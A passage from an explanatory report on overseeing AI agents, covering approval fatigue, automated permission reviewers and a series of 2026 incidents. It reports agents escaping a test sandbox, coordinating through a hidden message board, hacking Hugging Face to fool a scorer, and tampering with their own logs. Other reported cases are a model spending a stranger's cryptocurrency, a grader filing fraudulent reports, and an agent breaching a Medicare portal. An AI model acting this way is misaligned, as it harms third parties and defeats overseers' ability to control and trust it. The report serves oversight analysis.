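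Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more worrying. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose own database is at stake. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been hastier to begin with. Even so, 17% is a poor result so early in a session, before the testers had much time to get tired.

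If the theatre's staff were as inattentive as the testers and caught 13.6% of destructive actions, the chance of an accident in 10,000 sessions would fall only from 63% to 58%.

People are better at reviewing an agent's plans than its permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Many of those rejections must be about taste or design, but they show that people read the plans. A plan is written in ordinary language and concerns something the user cares about, while a permission request often contains a long command that the user may not understand.

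The number of approval requests matters too. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), and only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. An agent that asked only before those actions would make two or three requests in a session of 300 tool calls. However, it is difficult to decide which actions are irreversible. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, for example, while Ou places emails in a milder group. Anthropic also used Claude to classify the actions, and Claude couldn't see all of the customers' systems.

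In November 2026, Thoughtworks' *Human-in-the-loop theater* gave that name to the practice of having a person approve an agent's actions without really checking them. The November edition of Thoughtworks' *Technology Radar* (2026) links the danger to developers who run several agents at once, because their attention becomes the bottleneck. If six agents each ask a question every ten minutes, the developer gets one every 100 seconds, all day, about six different pieces of work. Thoughtworks advises teams to consider how much they can review before they add more sessions.

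In 2025, Mitchell and Ghosh recommended that people keep some control over agents. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), they and Samir Passi argue that people often can't exercise that control. They write that suppliers tell users to check an agent's work but give them almost no means of doing it well, and that long use of automation erodes the skills a reviewer needs. They want developers to design agents around what a human overseer can take in, and to treat this as no less important than what the agent can do. The position paper relies largely on research into earlier kinds of automation, but the results with paid testers fit its argument well.

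### How much autonomy users grant

People grant agents more autonomy as they get used to them. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default, so part of the rise may come from users eventually changing that setting.

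Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. It therefore advises governments against requiring a person to approve every action, which it expects would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, recommends a similar approach, which he calls being "on the loop", where people build and manage the process in which agents work instead of inspecting everything the agents produce.

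Anthropic sells the agent and would benefit if governments took this advice, but its own test of permission requests supports the advice. The interruptions are weaker evidence of good oversight. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also take on harder work, which could explain some of their interruptions. Watching an agent only helps when a mistake is slow enough to interrupt, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

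People also seem to oversee agents least on the most complex tasks. Among Anthropic's customers, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes counted human involvement where there was none.

### Automated approval

If people approve nearly everything an agent asks to do, a company can have software review the requests instead. Fixed rules can handle the obvious cases, such as letting an agent read project files. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model judges the rest by what the user asked for and what the action would do. Anthropic shows this reviewer the user's messages and the agent's commands but hides the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the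 user.

Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the commands shown to the paid testers, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that it had let through, so adding one of them to the automated check would have blocked almost no additional commands.

Those commands were clearly dangerous, though. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the reviewer missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The reviewer also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which usually means only that the agent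 has to try again.

At catch rates of 83% to 89%, the theatre's 63% chance of an accident would fall to between 10% and 16%. That is far lower than the 58% with inattentive staff, but still high enough to require backups. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. But in October 2026 it announced that automated approval would become the default in most of its Claude apps, so many people who have never used a command line will rely on it.

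### The critics' rejoinder

Critics can still object that these limits remove much of what makes an agent useful. Without access to the calendar, the payment card and the messaging app, Whittaker's concert-booking agent can only suggest a concert, as a chatbot could. Having to approve an agent's actions can also slow programmers down. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, users completed about 25% more code changes, according to Anthropic, although more enthusiastic users may have adopted it first.

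People switch off limits that annoy them, which reduces the protection those limits provide in practice. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either bypassed the permission checks or told the software not to ask again about a command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. Some of these sessions probably ran in a sandbox, where skipping the checks is reasonable, but it is unlikely that all of them did.

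The third objection is that small firms lack the skill to set limits. The theatre may have nobody who knows what a database role is. Crane, who runs a software company, didn't know what his token could do. BCG found that only 5% of companies had the controls it considers necessary. Mitchell and colleagues complain that users carry almost all the burden of oversight, when suppliers and employers should share it.

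The first objection is right about personal assistants but much weaker for software, where an agent can do a year's work on a copy. The other two are arguments for better defaults. Railway's delay protects even customers who don't know about it, and they don't get tired of it because they don't have to do anything. A small firm can't design a permission system, but it can choose a supplier whose product is restricted by default and lets users undo deletions.

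### Which tasks suit each approach

Limiting permissions works best when the agent can do nearly all the work on a copy and someone can easily check the result. Programming with good tests is the clearest example. Sorting documents, drafting replies and analysing sales also qualify, as long as the agent can't send anything. Nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, so much of the reassuring evidence comes from the field where limits work best.

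Even in software, checking has become harder. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026), a report on a June meeting of senior engineers, says that agents now produce code far faster than teams can verify that it is sound. It urges engineers to stop assuming that reading the code guarantees quality, and to invest in faster tests.

Withholding permission makes more sense than limiting it when the task itself is the step that could do harm and can't be undone, as with paying a new supplier or releasing a patient's records. It also makes sense when checking the agent's work takes as long as doing it, since the agent then saves no time and adds the risk of mistakes.

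Many jobs can be divided between an agent and an employee. The agent can write a change to the theatre's database, test it on a copy and prepare the commands to reverse it. An employee can then make a backup and run the change on the live system on a quiet morning. The employee makes one decision that day instead of 50, and can check the test results first. If the theatre has no such employee and has never tried restoring its backup, it should probably keep the agent away from the live database until it has tried a restore.

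## July to December 2026: warnings about agents that are capable and still exceed their instructions

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that agents it was testing had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. Most earlier warnings were about agents that made too many errors to be trusted with the access people had given them, whereas these agents used considerable skill to gain access that nobody had meant them to have.

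### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit known flaws in software. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking, to see the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

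The agents got round both restrictions. They found a place to leave messages for one another, then used it to share discoveries and divide up work. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the events of 7 to 13 July. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the groups identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and that 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on sale, played a smaller part.

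Cameron (2026) reports in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face said its own AI had been integral to detecting it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI started the investigation that traced the attack to its own agents only after an internal alert on 19 July.

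OpenAI could have known much sooner. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it admits that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the board. OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

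The known damage was small. Hugging Face said that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and it found no sign of changes to its public models. OpenAI first called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident" and later a "warning shot". It paused some of its training and moved staff to security and alignment work. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold while the company looked for more evidence that its models were aligned.

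### Cheating or going rogue?

Early reports said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce an answer to any task without solving it in the intended way. The agents expected the automated scorer to detect this and fail them, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and then fool it. They also ran a large project to alter the logs of their own actions. The effort was wasted because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had reached its answer.

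Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had cheated to do what it was asked, and had not "gone rogue". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, without implying that the model had malicious goals of its own. He added that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

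Both men spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings, which favour Hobbhahn's view. "Cheating" still describes the agents' behaviour, since nearly all of it was aimed at passing the test. But it is hard to say they did what they were asked when most of their effort went into deceiving the scorer.

Training probably encouraged this. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, argued in September that when a scoring program misses a cheat, it rewards the cheat and makes similar ones more likely. OpenAI's own review supports his argument. Complicated kinds of cheating became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model, and the training rewarded them.

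The agents also behaved worst when they were stuck. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198, some of which may be impossible, made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Anyone who gives an agent a job with no acceptable way to fail creates a milder version of this problem. OpenAI says it is now training models to point out that a task is broken, ask for clarification or stop.

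### What Marcus revised and what he kept

A year after he called agents mostly a dud, Gary Marcus told PBS on 31 August that these systems were "getting stronger and more powerful". In the transcript by Brangham and Norris, he attributed this partly to loops that make a system retry until it gets something right. This is a substantial concession because retrying weakens his earlier argument that errors in a long task add up to failure.

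Marcus spent more of the interview on OpenAI than on its models. He said the company had failed to contain the agents properly or monitor them, and had ignored warning signs. Stephen Casper of Harvard also told Stokel-Walker that the test appeared neither well isolated nor well monitored. Joshua Saxe, a former AI security worker at Meta, called the testing itself "totally normal" and said the models' ability had changed. Marcus wants evolving industry standards that companies must keep up with, like those in finance, and criminal liability for companies that ignore them and cause harm.

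Marcus still held that agents don't understand prohibitions, such as an instruction not to steal credentials. The published evidence fits this claim rather badly. To show how poor the monitoring was, he read out an agent's reasoning that its attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". He was right that a monitor should have caught such a sentence, but it also shows that the agent had classified its action correctly and carried on.

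OpenAI published other examples. One agent reasoned that its task did not cover the real Hugging Face and that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm there. It paused until another agent posted "GO" on the message board, then treated the post as permission. A few agents read the board, called the activity unethical and refused to take part.

The agents seem to have recognised the limits but given them too little weight once they were stuck. Marcus could answer that a model can produce the right words about a rule without understanding it. That may be true, but an agent with no grasp of authorisation would be unlikely to sort permitted actions from forbidden ones this well. Zvi Mowshowitz takes a similar view of another of OpenAI's disclosures in the newsletter thezvi. He welcomed the company's openness and its new controls, but wrote that a model which circumvents its restrictions to finish a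 task is fundamentally misaligned. Helping it remember its instructions better would reduce the number of incidents without correcting the misalignment.

Better models should help if agents break rules because they don't understand them, but not necessarily if agents understand the rules and override them.

The warnings of 2025 therefore fared differently.

| Warning in 2025 | After July 2026 |
|---|---|
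| Small errors pile up until a long task fails | Wrong for this kind of work, as METR's time horizons had already suggested |
| Written limits don't reliably hold an agent | Stronger, because agents noted the limits and went past them |
| Users can't rely on an agent's own account | Stronger, because agents tampered with logs as well |
| An agent with broad access is dangerous | Still true, but an agent with narrow access may also be able to widen it |

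### Can technical limits still hold?

The case in the last row is a problem for people who would rather limit agents' permissions than withhold them, because a flaw in the system around an agent in effect grants permissions that nobody knows about. OpenAI had tested the agents' isolation beforehand, and they still found a way out.

The conditions were unusual, though. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test, reduced their safeguards and let some of them reason for far longer than its customers can. It later built a test of how readily a model compromises the infrastructure around it while working on ExploitGym. Running the model with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions could cut this tendency more than a hundredfold. A shop's refund agent is therefore very unlikely to behave like this. But a company that gives a strong coding agent a command line should assume the agent may find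 a forgotten password or an unpatched server, and should test the limits it sets against an agent that is trying to get past them.

OpenAI's other main remedy is to monitor models' written reasoning, which it now requires whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A 30-minute limit would have been quick enough for the July attack, which built up over days, but not for the PocketOS agent, which needed only nine seconds. Monitoring may also be getting less effective. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's evaluations of its newer Astra model found a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning can reveal about misbehaviour.

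### OpenAI's 19 published cases

In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing reports of misbehaviour by its models under a new disclosure framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first six. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

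In one case, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. It questioned several times whether this was ethical but went ahead. The automated grader did not consistently flag this, and it marked some of the resulting answers correct.

In another, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family needed to make a payment to finish a task. It found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet, reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned" because anyone could steal them, and spent some of them. This is a worse failure than Operator's unapproved purchase of eggs, because Operator used an account that its user had given it access to. A spending cap on the user's card would also not have protected a stranger's wallet.

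In a case from 6 October, a model working as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. A company that uses one agent to check another should consider that the checking agent may also misbehave.

OpenAI admitted these cases against its own interest, which is good evidence that they happened. Its explanations are harder for outsiders to check, and the company decides what to publish. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune that American transparency laws so far wouldn't cover such events and that voluntary disclosure has its limits.

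### The Medicare portal

The case with the largest political effect began when OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June 2026 the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this date from documents tabled in parliament. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had earlier given it as 18 July.

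Woodward's defence of the Hugging Face agents doesn't apply to the agent that breached the Australian health department's website, because nobody had asked it to hack anything. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, compared the data to something behind a fence that was not particularly high. He said the agent climbed over and "it wasn't asked to", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

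OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, or had deleted anything. Marles described the data as not particularly sensitive. Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and his strongest complaint was about the delay. OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August, after a review of what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs. It waited another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and then emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The email came 83 days after the breach. Government staff took almost 36 hours to open it, and nine days went by before the prime minister's office heard.

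On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that breach mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. One was to consider changing the criminal law, and the review suggested an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model they developed, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Legislation is due in 2027.

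This would move some of the responsibility away from the people who use agents. After the Replit and PocketOS deletions, critics could ask why the customer had no separate backup. Services Australia wasn't a customer and had never given the agent any access. A better-protected portal would have helped, but the agency had no say in what the agent was allowed to attempt.

### Ordinary accidents

Agents also kept making simpler mistakes, though the evidence for these is much weaker. In September a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* calls this an allegation and relies on the developer's post, which the developer or Reddit has since deleted. Even if the number is exact, it is a poor measure of the loss, because many files in a software project can be copies of other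 people's code that a tool can download again.

In July an agent reportedly mistook a production database for a test one, and in October another reportedly deleted a season of Swedish television. Both reports should count as allegations unless a log or a statement from the data's owner supports them. They are plausible because each resembles accidents that companies have confirmed. If the July report is accurate, the agent misidentified the database and may not have detected that it was exceeding its instructions.

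### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

For its report *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the data security company Cyera searched more than 7,200 public reports and verified 344 cases, from September 2023 to May 2026, of damage by agents that were relevant to businesses. In 188 of them, the agent caused the damage without any outside attacker.

Cyera sells protection against this kind of damage. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026), which uses the Hugging Face break-in as an example, is part of a series promoting the launch of its product Agent Guardian. The company therefore has a reason to count generously and make the total sound alarming, but that doesn't make the cases false. The 188 cases are useful evidence that agents cause real losses when nobody is attacking them, and a security team could learn a lot from them.

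Counts of public cases, such as Cyera's, can't show whether agents are becoming safer, because they depend on how many sessions people run, how often a session goes wrong, and what share of the accidents become public. A count could rise from 40 cases one year to 120 the next even if sessions went wrong less often, because people ran more sessions or more of the accidents became public.

| | Sessions | Accidents | Share made public | Cases counted | Accident rate |
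|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 400 | 10% | 40 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Second year, if agents became safer | 10 million | 1,200 | 10% | 120 | 1 in 8,333 |
| Second year, if agents became more dangerous | 10 million | 12,000 | 1% | 120 | 1 in 833 |

*All figures are illustrative.*

The number of reported cases triples in both versions of the second year, even though agents have become about three times safer in one and about three times more dangerous in the other. The share of cases made public could easily change that much. It could rise because reporters look harder for such stories after a famous accident, or fall because a company may not bother to mention its tenth minor deletion.

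The incident counts in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* depend partly on what developers disclose. Of the 24 incidents that METR took from public documents, 13 came from Anthropic's safety report on one model, Mythos Preview, seven from its report on Opus 4.7 and one from its report on Opus 4.6. These counts don't show how much more often one model misbehaves than another, because Anthropic may have tested Mythos Preview for longer or described more of what it found. A developer that publishes nothing would have no incidents on such a list. METR also left out many cases of cheating from its own tests and kept those it found most interesting.

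OpenAI's 19 cases have the same weakness, although the company has said roughly how many runs it reviewed. Dividing 19 by "billions" would give a tiny and meaningless rate, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish, a single case can involve hundreds of agents, and most of the runs were training exercises that gave an agent little chance to harm anyone.

A useful figure would be the number of harmful actions per million sessions, with the definition of harm, the kinds of work, the permissions and the thoroughness of the search kept the same each time. Failing that, a developer could replay the same risky situations with every new model and publish how many runs went wrong. OpenAI already has such a test for attacks on infrastructure, and it says it now monitors all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic for misbehaviour. It could therefore publish both the number of incidents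 and the number of runs.
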